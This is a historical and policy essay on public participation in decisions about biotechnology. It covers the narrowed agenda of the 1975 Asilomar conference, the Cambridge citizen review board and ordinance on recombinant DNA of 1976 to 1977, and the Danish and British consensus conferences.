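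Meanwhile, the danger began to look smaller. Two British researchers had already reported at Asilomar that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass new genes to other gut bacteria. In 1977 experts meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that turning K-12 into a dangerous gut microbe was not a serious hazard. Biologists also learned that bacteria generally can't express animal genes in their natural form. NIH kept the substance of the Asilomar rules until the end of 1978, then began to relax them. By 1981, Fogelman notes in a legal study, officials proposing a further revision were asking whether recombinant DNA posed any special danger.

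### What Asilomar left out, and who decided

The official programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), consists almost entirely of technical sessions. It also lists a talk on public policy after lunch on the first day and an evening session by lawyers that was to "touch on ethical issues". David Baltimore, an MIT biologist and one of the organisers, opened the meeting by setting aside the genetic alteration of human beings and military uses of the technique. Yi, following the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, attributes the exclusion of human alteration to a fear that its ethical and political difficulties would obscure the technical discussion.

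In a letter of 22 May 1975 to the head of the US arms control agency, Baltimore explained that the organisers had left out weapons because they were "more concerned about the potential public health consequences" of current research (Baltimore 1975). He then asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention, which had just come into force, covered recombinant DNA. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Matthew Cobb, a historian of genetics, writes that the treaty had apparently dealt with the matter before the meeting (Cobb 2025). If the organisers believed this in February, they were no longer certain by May.

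Cobb adds that the Soviet Union had recently started a large secret weapons programme and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. An open discussion is unlikely to have exposed them, but it might have prompted someone to ask Baltimore's question about the treaty earlier, in front of the press.

Commercial control is different, because nobody seems to have excluded it from the agenda. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors, although both had signed the letter calling for the pause. Cobb describes Berg as horrified when he learned of the application a few weeks before the meeting. Yi shows that Stanford's licensing manager had approached Berg about patents the year before, and that Berg had expressed reservations. In January 1975 John Morrow, who had done some of the key experiments, wrote to Berg, Cohen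 and Boyer to complain about the application. Stanford biochemists met in Berg's office to discuss their options, including dropping the application, but it went ahead.

Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the talks on safety, and most people at Asilomar didn't know about the patent. When another co-author of the early experiments asked Cohen about it there, he refused to discuss it. Researchers from Merck, General Electric and Searle were also at the meeting, so commercial interest was no secret. But the scientists were asking the public to trust them to regulate themselves while a university was quietly seeking to patent the method. Cobb thinks that if this had become public, self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich quick.

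The guest list narrowed the discussion further. Donald Brown, who chaired one of the working groups, asked Signer about the risks of mixing bacterial genes with those of higher organisms. Signer proposed to talk about eugenics and who controlled the direction of research, and was not invited. Berg did invite Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist with similar views, but Beckwith stayed away.

Historians disagree about how calculated this was. In an email quoted in *Spineless again*, by the campaign group Biosafety Now, Susan Wright calls Asilomar "an inherently political event" meant to support a decision already taken, that NIH would run voluntary controls. On this account, the organisers had to keep fundamental questions out. The 1974 letter fits, because its signers had already asked NIH for a committee and guidelines. But Baltimore's letter reads more as if the organisers thought one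 problem was urgent and put off the rest. Both accounts could be true, since the committee's five members may have had different motives.

### The critics' case

Science for the People, a group that Boston-area scientists had formed in the political climate of the 1960s, objected during the meeting. On the third morning, participants received its *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA* (Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues). Nine molecular biologists and bacterial geneticists, including Signer, had signed it. They wrote that decisions "must not be made without public participation", doubted that their profession could regulate the work wisely on its own, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had more of a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter at the meeting.

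Kennedy complained more bluntly that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Krimsky later suggested what the organisers might have done instead, such as taking nominations from health organisations, inviting papers openly, and bringing in environmental and workplace-safety groups. He admitted that this would have risked losing control of the issues.

The most developed version of the criticism is *CRISPR Democracy* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha 2015), written when biologists were planning a similar meeting on a new method of gene editing. It argues that experts reduce a broad choice to the risks they know best, so the public has to defer to them. Experts can then dismiss other concerns as misunderstandings of the science, but in the paper's account the neglected questions come back later in a worse form. Asilomar dealt with organisms escaping from laboratories,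 but not with their deliberate release, patents, or farmers and food supplies. Jasanoff and colleagues see the later fights over modified crops as citizens reopening all the questions that Asilomar had excluded.

The record shows that the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting deliberately narrowed the question, and that several of the subjects they left out became bitter disputes. It is much harder to show that the narrowing caused the disputes. British opposition to modified crops, for instance, developed alongside the BSE crisis, which had nothing to do with Asilomar. Discussing farming at the meeting might have prepared people for the argument, or it might only have started the argument 20 years sooner.

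The conference statement treats large-scale work as riskier, defers some of it, and warns of "even more difficult problems" in industry, medicine and agriculture. Jasanoff and colleagues therefore overstate the criticism when they write that differences between laboratory and industrial scale did not enter the discussion. The participants foresaw at least some of the problems and left them for later. That may be a worse failing than not foreseeing them, but it calls for a different remedy, such as setting a date and choosing a body to take up the postponed questions.

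It also isn't clear that the scientists chose the risks they knew best. Whether a bacterium can survive in the gut and start an epidemic is a question for specialists in infectious disease, few of whom attended. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause them. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. A few months later he called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". The organisers conceded in their statement that molecular biologists don't generally do the experiments needed to test survival outside the laboratory. The scientists had chosen a question that their profession could act on but was less well equipped to answer. A wider guest list might therefore have improved even the narrow debate, and perhaps spared laboratories some unnecessary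 precautions.

### The organisers' reply

Defenders of Asilomar say it succeeded because it was narrow. One of the few non-scientists there later brought many of its leaders back, along with historians, ethicists and officials, to mark the twenty-fifth anniversary. According to *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), an article republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, those at the reunion agreed that the original meeting had worked only because the organisers had deliberately confined it to safety. The participants had only just agreed on containment before lunch on the last day, so they would not have settled eugenics and patents as well.

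This is convincing for the laboratories, which had rules seven months after the letter and a national system by the following summer. It is less convincing for the public, since by Fredrickson's own account "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" followed. The narrow question led to a quick answer among people who accepted it as the right one, but also to a long quarrel with those who didn't.

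The organisers also say that the precautions worked. Jasanoff and colleagues quote Berg's claim in 2008 that Asilomar let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". No epidemic came out of a recombinant DNA laboratory in those years, but that doesn't show that the precautions prevented one. The rules were relaxed because the danger turned out to be small, so there would probably have been no epidemic even without them. Researchers in San Francisco also broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene, according to Yi.

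Fredrickson sees this difficulty and proposes a stricter test, which is to ask whether the participants at Asilomar acted sensibly on what they knew in 1975, ignoring both the harms that never appeared and the benefits that did. By that test they did well on safety, because they were cautious in the face of ignorance and made it possible to loosen the rules later. Their omissions are harder to defend, since Signer, Mertz and the open letter had all raised the wider questions by then, and Berg knew about the patent.

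Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, look back on the conference as the start of an exceptional era for public discussion of science policy. Such discussion did follow, though much of it came from people who objected to having been left out. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues almost the opposite, that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually led to distrust. Both claims are hard to test because there is only one American case to examine, and trust in science has risen and fallen for many other reasons.

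### A wider agenda, 50 years on

In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar for four days. They included social scientists, campaigners for and against modified crops, members of Indigenous peoples, artists and many young researchers. Weapons, which Baltimore had set aside in 1975, were one of five themes, along with artificial intelligence in biotechnology, synthetic cells and mirror life, the release of modified organisms, and public involvement.

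Cobb, who took part, reports that no single conclusion was possible. Instead, participants drafted nearly 30 statements and discussed them online for weeks afterwards. The organisers published every statement that about 30 people would sign, 27 in all. They called these "entreaties" so that people could sign without agreeing to every word. Two of them, on using biotechnology in conservation, only set out the arguments on both sides.

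The narrower agenda in 1975 may not fully explain why that meeting produced decisions and the broader one in 2025 produced talk. In 1975 scientists had stopped work and were waiting to hear whether they could resume, and a new federal committee was about to meet. Nobody was waiting for the result in 2025. A meeting with a broad agenda might have gone differently if it had to end in a decision.

Even with an open agenda, some subjects got little or no discussion. Human genetic alteration, which Baltimore had excluded in 1975, again went undebated. So did experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, although the organisers had specifically highlighted these. Gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, didn't come up much, even though their critics were present. Cobb isn't sure whether this was a collective mistake. Either way, an organiser who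 considers a subject essential will probably have to give it its own session.

Histories published around the anniversary have also changed the picture of 1975. Yi puts Mertz's doubts and the patent near the centre of a story that used to be mainly about responsible senior scientists. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, follows the debate into the regulation of the biotechnology industry around Boston. In both accounts, safety and commerce look much less separate than they did on the official programme.

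### Laypeople and the choice of innovation

Les Levidow, a British researcher, studied European panels of ordinary citizens on farm biotechnology, the kind of exercise Britain held in 1994, and found that they raised the wider questions only in part. The panels held governments to account for how they regulated the technology, but not for choosing it as the way to improve farming.

Suppose a panel hears that a crop engineered to survive weedkiller could cut farmers' costs. Its members may ask for longer trials, clear labels and independent inspectors. A government can grant all of this and keep funding the same research. To challenge the choice of research, the panel would have to compare the crop with other ways of controlling weeds, such as crop rotation or better machinery, and someone would have to invite witnesses who know about them. If the event is titled "plant biotechnology", such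 witnesses can seem irrelevant.

Levidow's finding weakens the hope that including laypeople would have been enough to overturn Asilomar's framing, since they would also have had to be able to change the question. It doesn't show that the panels secretly wanted to reject biotechnology. Better rules are worth having, and some members may have been content with the technology provided the rules were strict.

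### One question written three ways

Much depends on how the question is worded. In May 1974, for example, before the pause began, the *New York Times* reported that engineered bacteria might one day produce large supplies of insulin for people with diabetes. An organiser could have put that prospect to a panel in at least three ways.

| Question | Evidence the panel would need | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
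| Is it safe to make human insulin in bacteria? | Whether escaped bacteria survive, how well containment works, how pure the product is and what side effects it has | Microbiologists, infectious-disease doctors, laboratory workers, drug regulators |
| Should public money pay for the research? | Likely costs and benefits, what else the money could buy, whether companies would pay anyway, who would own the patents | Economists, funders, researchers in competing fields, patent lawyers |
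| What problem should diabetes research solve? | Who gets the disease and why, who goes without treatment, what patients find hardest to live with | People with diabetes and their families, nurses, public health specialists, health insurers |

A panel could reasonably find the bacteria safe and still decide that the money would do more good elsewhere. Under the third question, it might also learn that some patients' main trouble was paying for insulin, which evidence about *E. coli* would not have shown. Jasanoff and colleagues point out that 35 years after the first engineered insulin, some Americans still could not afford it.

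The safety question still has practical advantages. It is the easiest to explain to people and the most likely to get a definite answer, and a regulator can act on that answer quickly. The funding question requires the attention of someone who controls a budget. The third question is the hardest to find a recipient for, because funders, companies, hospitals and universities all make decisions about what diabetes research is for. An organiser who wants to ask it should first find at least one of them willing to receive the answer.

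## Giving citizens a mandate: Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 to 1977

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of residents to advise it before it decided what to do about recombinant DNA research. The panel had an unusually clear mandate, meaning the authority, task and powers that a sponsor gives to a public debate or panel. The council made the panel's recommendations law less than two months after the panel finished its report. No biotechnology company chose a site in the city until three years later.

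### Harvard's plan reaches city hall

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest of the four federal grades, inside its biology building. In February 1976 it placed a classified advertisement in a local newspaper for a public meeting about the building work. As Scheffler recounts, the notice described a plan to "renovate" space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but didn't mention recombinant DNA, and few people came to the meeting.

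Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed the laboratory. Carroll Williams threatened to move offices if the university built it, and Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors might become infected. Worried scientists invited city councillor Barbara Ackermann to watch a university committee review the plan. According to the Distillations podcast episode *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), she had seen *The Andromeda Strain*, a film about a deadly microbe from space, the night before. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly paper, put the story on its cover. The city manager said in the article that the city did not need to get involved because nobody had raised a health issue.

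A secretary showed the article to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been picking fights with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. Scheffler thinks Vellucci also had serious reasons for concern. The mayor's supporters lived in industrial East Cambridge, close to workplaces they had little say in locating, and Vellucci suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work.

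The council held hearings before overflowing audiences on 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines, and on 7 July. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople. He then asked for a guarantee of zero risk, which no scientist could give. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biochemist whose own work was at stake, said that no recombinant DNA experiment had produced a known dangerous organism. Councillor David Clem asked what Ptashne would do if one did, and didn't get a satisfactory answer.

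Clem had decided early on that he couldn't judge the scientific risk, so he looked at how the safety rules had been made. He asked Maxine Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers, whether civilians should control the military, and argued that people with an interest in an activity shouldn't also regulate it, a principle a layperson can assess without knowing any biology. Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health to imagine the same thing happening in Brookline, the dean's home town, and the dean admitted some sympathy with the mayor's position. In Scheffler's view, the lasting effect of the hearings was to turn a matter of national research policy into one of local public health, over which Massachusetts cities had long had broad powers.

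Vellucci wanted to stop all the research for at least two years, but on 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" pause. Scheffler describes the pause as covering all recombinant DNA work, but according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), which appeared that autumn, it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The group complained that work at lower levels was continuing at both Harvard and MIT, and that Harvard had arranged the speakers on both sides of the hearings. With extensions, the pause lasted seven months.

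### Sullivan's design

The council also voted to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and left its design to the city manager, James Sullivan. In a City of Cambridge letter (1976) dated 6 August, Sullivan said he had rejected a proposal to appoint supporters and opponents of the research, together with a few neutral citizens, because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a proposal to appoint biologists and geneticists, which some people favoured because the subject was so complex. The city was dealing with the matter only because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He therefore approached residents from different walks of life and parts of the city.

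The board had nine members and eight votes, though accounts disagree about its size. Sullivan's letter names eight people, but its list is numbered up to nine and skips number four. The missing name is almost certainly Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who is known to have served. Science for the People also reported that nine people were appointed. The first chair, the health commissioner Francis Comunale, then gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left four women and four men voting, under a new chair, Daniel Hayes. Distillations and Cambridge Day (2026), a local news site, both give the number of members as seven, which doesn't match the documents from the time.

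None of the members did biological research, but several had more experience of government or health care than most citizens. Hayes was a businessman and former mayor, and another member was a former councillor who had chaired a health and hospitals committee. The panel also included a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, and a neighbourhood committee member. John Brusch was a doctor certified in infectious disease, the speciality that Asilomar had largely lacked. Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People, so Sullivan may not have kept every partisan off the review board.

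The board had to consider whether the P3 research proposed for Cambridge "may have any adverse effect on public health within the City". Sullivan told it to review the federal guidelines, the methods of containment, ways of checking that laboratories followed the rules, and plans for accidents such as a fire. If the members had taken "any" literally, they would have had to reject the research, since nobody could rule out every possible harm. They instead borrowed a standard from criminal trials and asked for proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

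The board could hire scientific consultants with Sullivan's approval and call on city staff for advice. It could take evidence from officials and residents, and ask for laboratory plans and reports from the universities' biohazard committees. It could not compel anyone to answer, but the universities had good reason to cooperate because their P3 work was on hold pending the result. Sullivan also asked the universities to send their biohazard committees' minutes to the health commissioner and to let the commissioner attend meetings, which would keep the city informed whatever the board decided.

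The board would submit its report to the commissioner as advice, and the council would make the decision. The letter set no deadline, but the end date of the pause served much the same purpose.

### How the board reached its verdict

The board met twice a week for more than four months, with some sessions open to the public and others closed. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, put the testimony at 75 hours, and Distillations gives more than 100 hours for testimony and deliberation together. The witnesses included NIH officials, well-known supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People, which Park and Thacher belonged to.

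Technicians would have been among the first people infected by anything that escaped. That spring, Science for the People's MIT chapter had surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others, and drawn attention to poor training and a lack of clean places to eat. The board's eventual recommendations included compulsory training and seats for technicians on the universities' safety committees.

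Krimsky wrote afterwards that many assurances about safety did not rest on hard data. Supporters of the research had argued from analogy and evolutionary theory, or had extrapolated far from a few results. Some board members doubted that the results of tests done under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory. The board also worried about harm that might take years to appear, which the federal guidelines had given less attention. One member compared the final stage to a jury in which jurors reach agreement by wearing one another out.

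Waddell (1990), in *The role of Pathos in the decision-making process*, studied the board to learn how speakers persuade policymakers, and concluded that emotional appeals are vital to decisions about science. Charles Bazerman, another scholar of rhetoric, puts the finding more strongly in his *Introduction* to a group of papers that includes one by Waddell. In his summary, appeals to feeling and to the speaker's character drove the board's decisions behind "a public facade of rational argument".

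The board had described itself differently. It wrote that the "empathy factor", meaning concern that the universities might lose money or researchers, was "never an issue in the deliberations". Both descriptions could be correct, since people can resist sympathy for scientists and still respond to fear or trust.

People who can't check the data aren't obviously wrong to judge the character of witnesses. Park and Thacher point out that senior politicians choose between experts in much the same way. But a panel that does this may reward whoever performs best. According to Cambridge Day, the supporters of the research had both the more polished argument and the existing data on their side, so it is hard to know how much the polish mattered.

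### The report and the law

The board finished its report on 21 December 1976 and the council received it on 5 January. The board's members agreed unanimously that P3 research should go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra conditions. Joseph Dalton covered the meeting for the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*. His article, *DNA, Eventually*, quotes the Nobel laureate George Wald, who opposed the research, as saying that the board had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed.

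On 7 February Vellucci tried once more to ban the research completely and lost. The council then adopted the board's recommendations by 9 votes to 0. Vellucci voted for them but filed an affidavit recording his opposition (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The table gives the main additions in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977).

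| Subject | Rule in Cambridge |
|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | A written manual of procedures and compulsory safety training |
| Universities' biohazard committees | Members from several disciplines, a technician, and at least one outsider approved by the city's health board |
| P3 experiments | Only with weakened bacteria that NIH had certified to a standard called EK2 |
| Organisms | Checks on the purity of the strain, and tests for resistance to common antibiotics |
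| Workers' health | Attempts to detect laboratory organisms in workers' guts; investigation of every unusual illness |
| City oversight | A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review proposals and visit laboratories |
| Penalties | $200 a day, and possible closure |
| Forbidden work | Anything that the federal rules classed as needing more than P3 with EK2 |

The most important change, which the table doesn't show, was that the ordinance applied to everyone in the city, whoever funded their work. NIH's guidelines applied only to research that it funded. Under the ordinance, any later NIH decision to move an experiment to a lower level of containment also needed the approval of the city's committee.

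The board, a lay panel, chose its precautions from those that specialists had proposed, but required more of them than NIH did. Hayes told Dalton that the board's conditions came from other groups that had studied the research, and that the EK2 rule began with a University of Michigan study. The board feared that NIH would downgrade some P4 experiments to P3, and wanted "one more caution" that would put little burden on researchers. Meselson thought this excessive, because in his view P3 with EK2 would be safe enough even for P4 experiments.

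Cambridge's rules hindered some researchers more than Hayes expected. David Baltimore at MIT complained to the university's provost that work "legal by NIH" standards was forbidden in Cambridge. Melvin Chalfen, the new health commissioner, admitted that many local biologists felt severely handicapped compared with colleagues elsewhere. Chalfen thought scientists had a motive to create suitably weakened organisms where none existed. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) mentions that the Harvard biologist Thomas Maniatis moved work to Cold Spring Harbor, in New York.

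The pause did not delay Harvard much, since its P3 laboratory would not have been ready before May 1977. Harvard never used the laboratory as planned. Matthew Cobb explains on Distillations that by the time everything was in place, NIH had relaxed its rules so far that nobody needed the laboratory, and it became offices.

### The first company arrives

The board had also asked the federal government to extend its guidelines to industry and to keep a register of laboratory workers so that researchers could study their long-term health. Congress never passed a law on the subject, so regulating companies was left to the towns where they chose to locate.

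Scientists from several countries, including some from Harvard and MIT, founded Biogen in 1978. In 1980 the company wrote to ask about opening a laboratory in East Cambridge, and its letter revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its own rules two years earlier. The city had largely lost interest once it had regulated Harvard and MIT, and the Biohazards Committee had lost so many members that its chair had warned it would soon no longer be properly constituted.

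Sullivan revived the committee, and Biogen worked closely with it on new rules. Cambridge had written the 1977 ordinance for university research, which seldom used more than 10 litres of culture, and even a pilot plant would need at least ten times as much. At the public hearings, a former member of the review board, speaking as "Mrs. Average Citizen", said that people living near the site were very frightened. The reconvened board found that many homes and businesses there had wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which were notorious for leaking into basements. Biogen promised to sterilise its waste before it reached these pipes.

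Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It refused a full annual public review of its permit, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building that the city might then close. The city settled for an annual inspection. In April 1981 the council approved the new ordinance by 8 votes to 1, with Vellucci against. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that companies would have to pay for a professional enforcement staff. "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?" asked councillor Saundra Graham. Biogen's president said the ordinance held "no surprises".

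The company had much more influence on this second law than Harvard had on the first. That doesn't necessarily make it a bad law, since the city got the sterilised waste and the enforcement staff. But while the citizen panel had settled the rules for universities, the company and the city negotiated those for industry, with the panel's help.

In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president sampled water from nearby sewer drains. The project survived, and when the pilot plant opened the next year, Vellucci attended the ribbon-cutting and joked that Biogen's treasurer was on the way to city hall with the taxes.

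By 2000 the city had more than 40 firms doing recombinant DNA work (Lipson and Chalfen, 2000, *Local recombinant DNA ordinance*). Sam Lipson, who chairs what is now the Cambridge Biosafety Committee, told Cambridge Day in 2026 that 130 biotechnology companies held permits. The same article reports that eight other cities and two states passed their own laws, a count that probably refers to the early years. Scheffler counts 90 communities in the Boston area with such rules by 2024, most of the rules adopted with companies in mind.

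### Did the rules attract the industry?

Scheffler argues that local regulation helped the industry grow by making it easier for companies to borrow money for laboratories. A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary office space and was hard to convert to any other use. Venture investors preferred to pay for scientists, so young companies needed construction loans from banks. These companies had few products and large losses, and bankers could not value discoveries that might never happen. Lenders also worried that neighbours would delay a building or stop it from opening, a risk that settled rules reduced. Lenders and landlords began asking the Cambridge committee for documents showing that a company had been through its approval process.

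The companies' behaviour supports this. One of Biogen's investors had warned against Cambridge because of its committee. But a company vice-president concluded that in Cambridge "the battle has been fought" (quotation abridged), while neighbouring towns remained uncertain.

Another company, Genetics Institute, tried those towns first. In Somerville, which had no rules, it described the early fears as the work of radicals and publicity-seeking politicians. About 200 residents came to a meeting and were not reassured. The city seemed ready to consider a complete ban. In Boston, hundreds of people turned out in a neighbourhood that was already fighting a hospital power plant. The company opened a laboratory there but moved to Cambridge in 1982 when it needed room for manufacturing.

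The later text of the law also fits the argument, because a banker could learn from it fairly precisely how a laboratory might lose its permit or be closed. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), every user needs a permit that the city renews annually, and work at the highest level of containment is still forbidden. But officials can refuse to renew a permit only after a hearing, and only if the holder has materially broken the rules. They can close a laboratory without a hearing if it poses an immediate and severe threat to health.

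The obvious rival explanation is that the companies wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Biogen's American advisers told their European colleagues that being close to one of the two was "of key importance" and in practice meant Cambridge. The founders of Genetics Institute wanted to be within 15 minutes of Harvard by public transport. Scheffler acknowledges the pull of the universities, both in the paper and in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025). That pull would explain why the industry came to the Boston area, but it explains less well why Genetics Institute ended up in Cambridge after trying Somerville and Boston, and here the rules probably made a difference.

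California is harder to reconcile with the theory. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly to avoid public demands for regulation in places like Berkeley. Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them. A large industry grew up there anyway, so strict local rules were clearly not necessary for its growth. Even Biogen began by avoiding such rules, with its first major laboratory in Geneva. Its co-founder Walter Gilbert took some experiments from Harvard to a British biological warfare centre because he feared delays in Cambridge.

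Timing also matters, because much of the evidence about lenders comes from the late 1980s and the 1990s, when the companies were already established. In a 1990 survey, two-thirds of companies still feared that local regulation would be an obstacle. By then NIH had also relaxed its guidelines, which made the Cambridge rules cheaper to follow. In the early 1980s, Cambridge badly wanted new jobs and taxes after losing much of its manufacturing, and it had empty land across the street from Biogen's first site.

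The evidence best supports a limited version of Scheffler's claim, that among several towns close to the same universities, the one that had already debated the research and written rules for it had an advantage. It is less clear that the rules helped by being strict, since clear but lenient rules might have reassured a bank just as well. The case is strong evidence against the fear, common among scientists in 1977, that local regulation would drive the research away for good.

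### What another organiser could copy

Cambridge's council could act under its public health powers, though nobody knew exactly how far these went until the mid-1980s, when the state's highest court upheld another Cambridge ban, on storing certain toxic chemicals. The court found that federal law didn't prevent a city from being stricter, though elsewhere it might. Park and Thacher noted in 1977 that many scientists and drug companies had come to support national legislation mainly because it could override local rules. An organiser should get legal advice on this before recruiting anyone, since a panel has no authority if the council it advises has no power to act.

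The debate also concerned a single laboratory, with an address, an owner and neighbours. A proposed fusion plant would offer the same opportunity, but a field such as nanotechnology mostly would not, because it is spread over many laboratories and products. Even in Cambridge, the council could only decide where the work took place. Ackermann remarked that if scientists couldn't do the research in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

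The question was close to a yes or no, which made agreement easier and gave the council something it could vote on. The board's main contribution was the conditions it set, so a mandate should explicitly invite them. The narrow question also left out broader ethical issues. In October 1976 The Harvard Crimson's editorial *DNA There Is Time to Think* (1976) urged the board to call for a national debate on the ethics of genetic engineering. The board replied, in effect, that such "profound philosophical issues" lay outside its task but needed the widest possible discussion. It added that scientists should not settle the balance of risks and benefits among themselves.

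A National Academy of Sciences forum that March included clergy, philosophers and a union official. Yet Wald observed there that people turned "with relief" to safety because it was a smaller subject. A council could give its panel a similarly narrow question and name another body to consider what the panel has to leave out.

Sullivan's method of choosing members is the riskiest part to imitate. Park and Thacher, who admired the board, warned that hand-picking members works only if the official wants an independent answer. A manager who wanted to please Harvard or Vellucci could have chosen an equally varied group of residents and got a different report. Random selection would remove that discretion, but it might well have missed the infectious-disease doctor.

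The board also had excellent critics nearby, scientists at Harvard and MIT who publicly opposed the research. Some suffered for it. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who testified against the research, recalls colleagues walking past him without a greeting for years. Park and Thacher believed this local opposition was a major reason the board could question what NIH and the universities told it. In a town with one employer and no dissenting experts, the organiser would have to find such witnesses elsewhere and pay for them to come.

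## Recruiting, informing and running a lay panel

James Sullivan chose the members of the Cambridge panel himself, so its independence depended largely on his good faith. In the Danish consensus conference, more people share such choices. A committee whose members represent rival interests checks the briefing, and the lay members write the questions and the report.

### The Danish procedure

The format started in American medicine. In the late 1970s the National Institutes of Health held "consensus development conferences" on medical practices. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* (2016) explains that scientific expertise could not supply clear answers about these practices. Specialists made up most of those panels. The Danish Board of Technology later filled the panels with laypeople and called specialists as witnesses.

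According to Sclove, the Board usually looked for a topic that worried people and was relevant to coming parliamentary business. The topic had to be broader than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. The Board then appointed a steering committee, which might consist of an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist, someone from a public interest group and a project manager from the Board. The committee's most important job was probably to screen the background paper, which the Board commissioned from an expert to map the political arguments. The panel has less reason to distrust the paper if both the industry researcher and the member from the public interest group accept it as fair.

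The Board recruited members by advertising in newspapers or writing to a random sample of 2,000 people. Applicants sent a one-page letter about their background and why they wanted to take part. The Board typically received 100 to 200 replies and picked about 15 people who roughly reflected the Danish population and had no significant knowledge of the topic or particular interest in it. Panels included factory workers, homemakers and refuse collectors as well as graduates.

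The panel met for two preparatory weekends. At the first, members discussed the background paper with a neutral facilitator and began to write their questions. The Board then looked for scientists, ethicists and people from unions, companies and environmental groups who could answer them. At the second weekend, members read more and refined the questions. The Board then finalised the list of experts and asked each for short spoken and written answers in plain language. This order makes it harder for the experts to set the agenda, though whoever writes the background paper still has a good deal of influence over it.

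The public part lasted four days. On the first day, each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions. On the second, the panel cross-examined the experts in front of an audience, then dismissed them and began to write. It wrote through the third day, with secretarial and editing help from the Board but full control over the content. On the fourth day, the experts could correct only plain factual errors, and the panel presented its report, usually 15 to 30 pages long, at a press conference in the parliament building.

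The location could vary. In September 1995 the Danish Board of Technology held a conference on gene therapy in a Copenhagen theatre. The Board's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* contains both the experts' papers and the panel's report, so that readers could compare them.

Each member gave about eight days in total. The organisers needed much longer, since participatory assessments take 2 to 12 months from start to finish, according to Sclove.

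Limiting the experts to factual corrections annoyed some of them. In Times Higher Education's *Lay panel to witnesses academic witnesses* (1994), Lars Klüver of the Danish Board described one who complained that the panel had used its own knowledge to reach conclusions on matters he wasn't asked about. Klüver thought this was much of the point of a lay panel. In his experience, lay reports were "much more goal-setting" than expert ones and dealt more openly with right and wrong.

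### Denmark in 1987 and Britain in 1994

The first Danish panel, in 1987, considered gene technology in industry and agriculture. Its best-known recommendation concerned public funding. The Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology* describes Danish lay advice that the government should not fund genetic modification, but Sclove mentions only that parliament excluded genetically modified animals from the first national biotechnology research programme. The panel therefore probably did not oppose funding for the whole field. That would fit a title covering both industry and agriculture, since people often judge modified bacteria in a factory tank differently from a modified cow.

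Another Danish panel returned to the subject of animals in 1992 and drew fine distinctions in its report. Members feared that patents would encourage people to treat animals, and perhaps one another, as mere objects. They thought that altered animals released into the wild could crowd out other species or pass on unwanted traits. But they saw no appreciable ecological danger in keeping engineered cows in a fenced field, and they supported freezing animal sperm and eggs to protect biodiversity.

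Britain's conference on plant biotechnology followed the Danish procedure closely. The Science Museum organised it, and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, which funds research in the field, paid for it. Writing in *The Independent* before the conference began, John Durant saw the council's decision to fund it as a sign that scientists were taking dialogue with the public more seriously. By contrast, the Open University says that the organisers acted out of interest in the format, when no decision on plant biotechnology was pressing.

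More than 400 people answered advertisements in regional newspapers. According to The Open University, a steering committee selected 16 of them as a cross-section by age, gender, education, region and interest. Watts (1994) reported in *Getting a taste of things to come* that the organisers chose the 16 at random. Both accounts could be partly right if the committee set categories and drew names at random within each.

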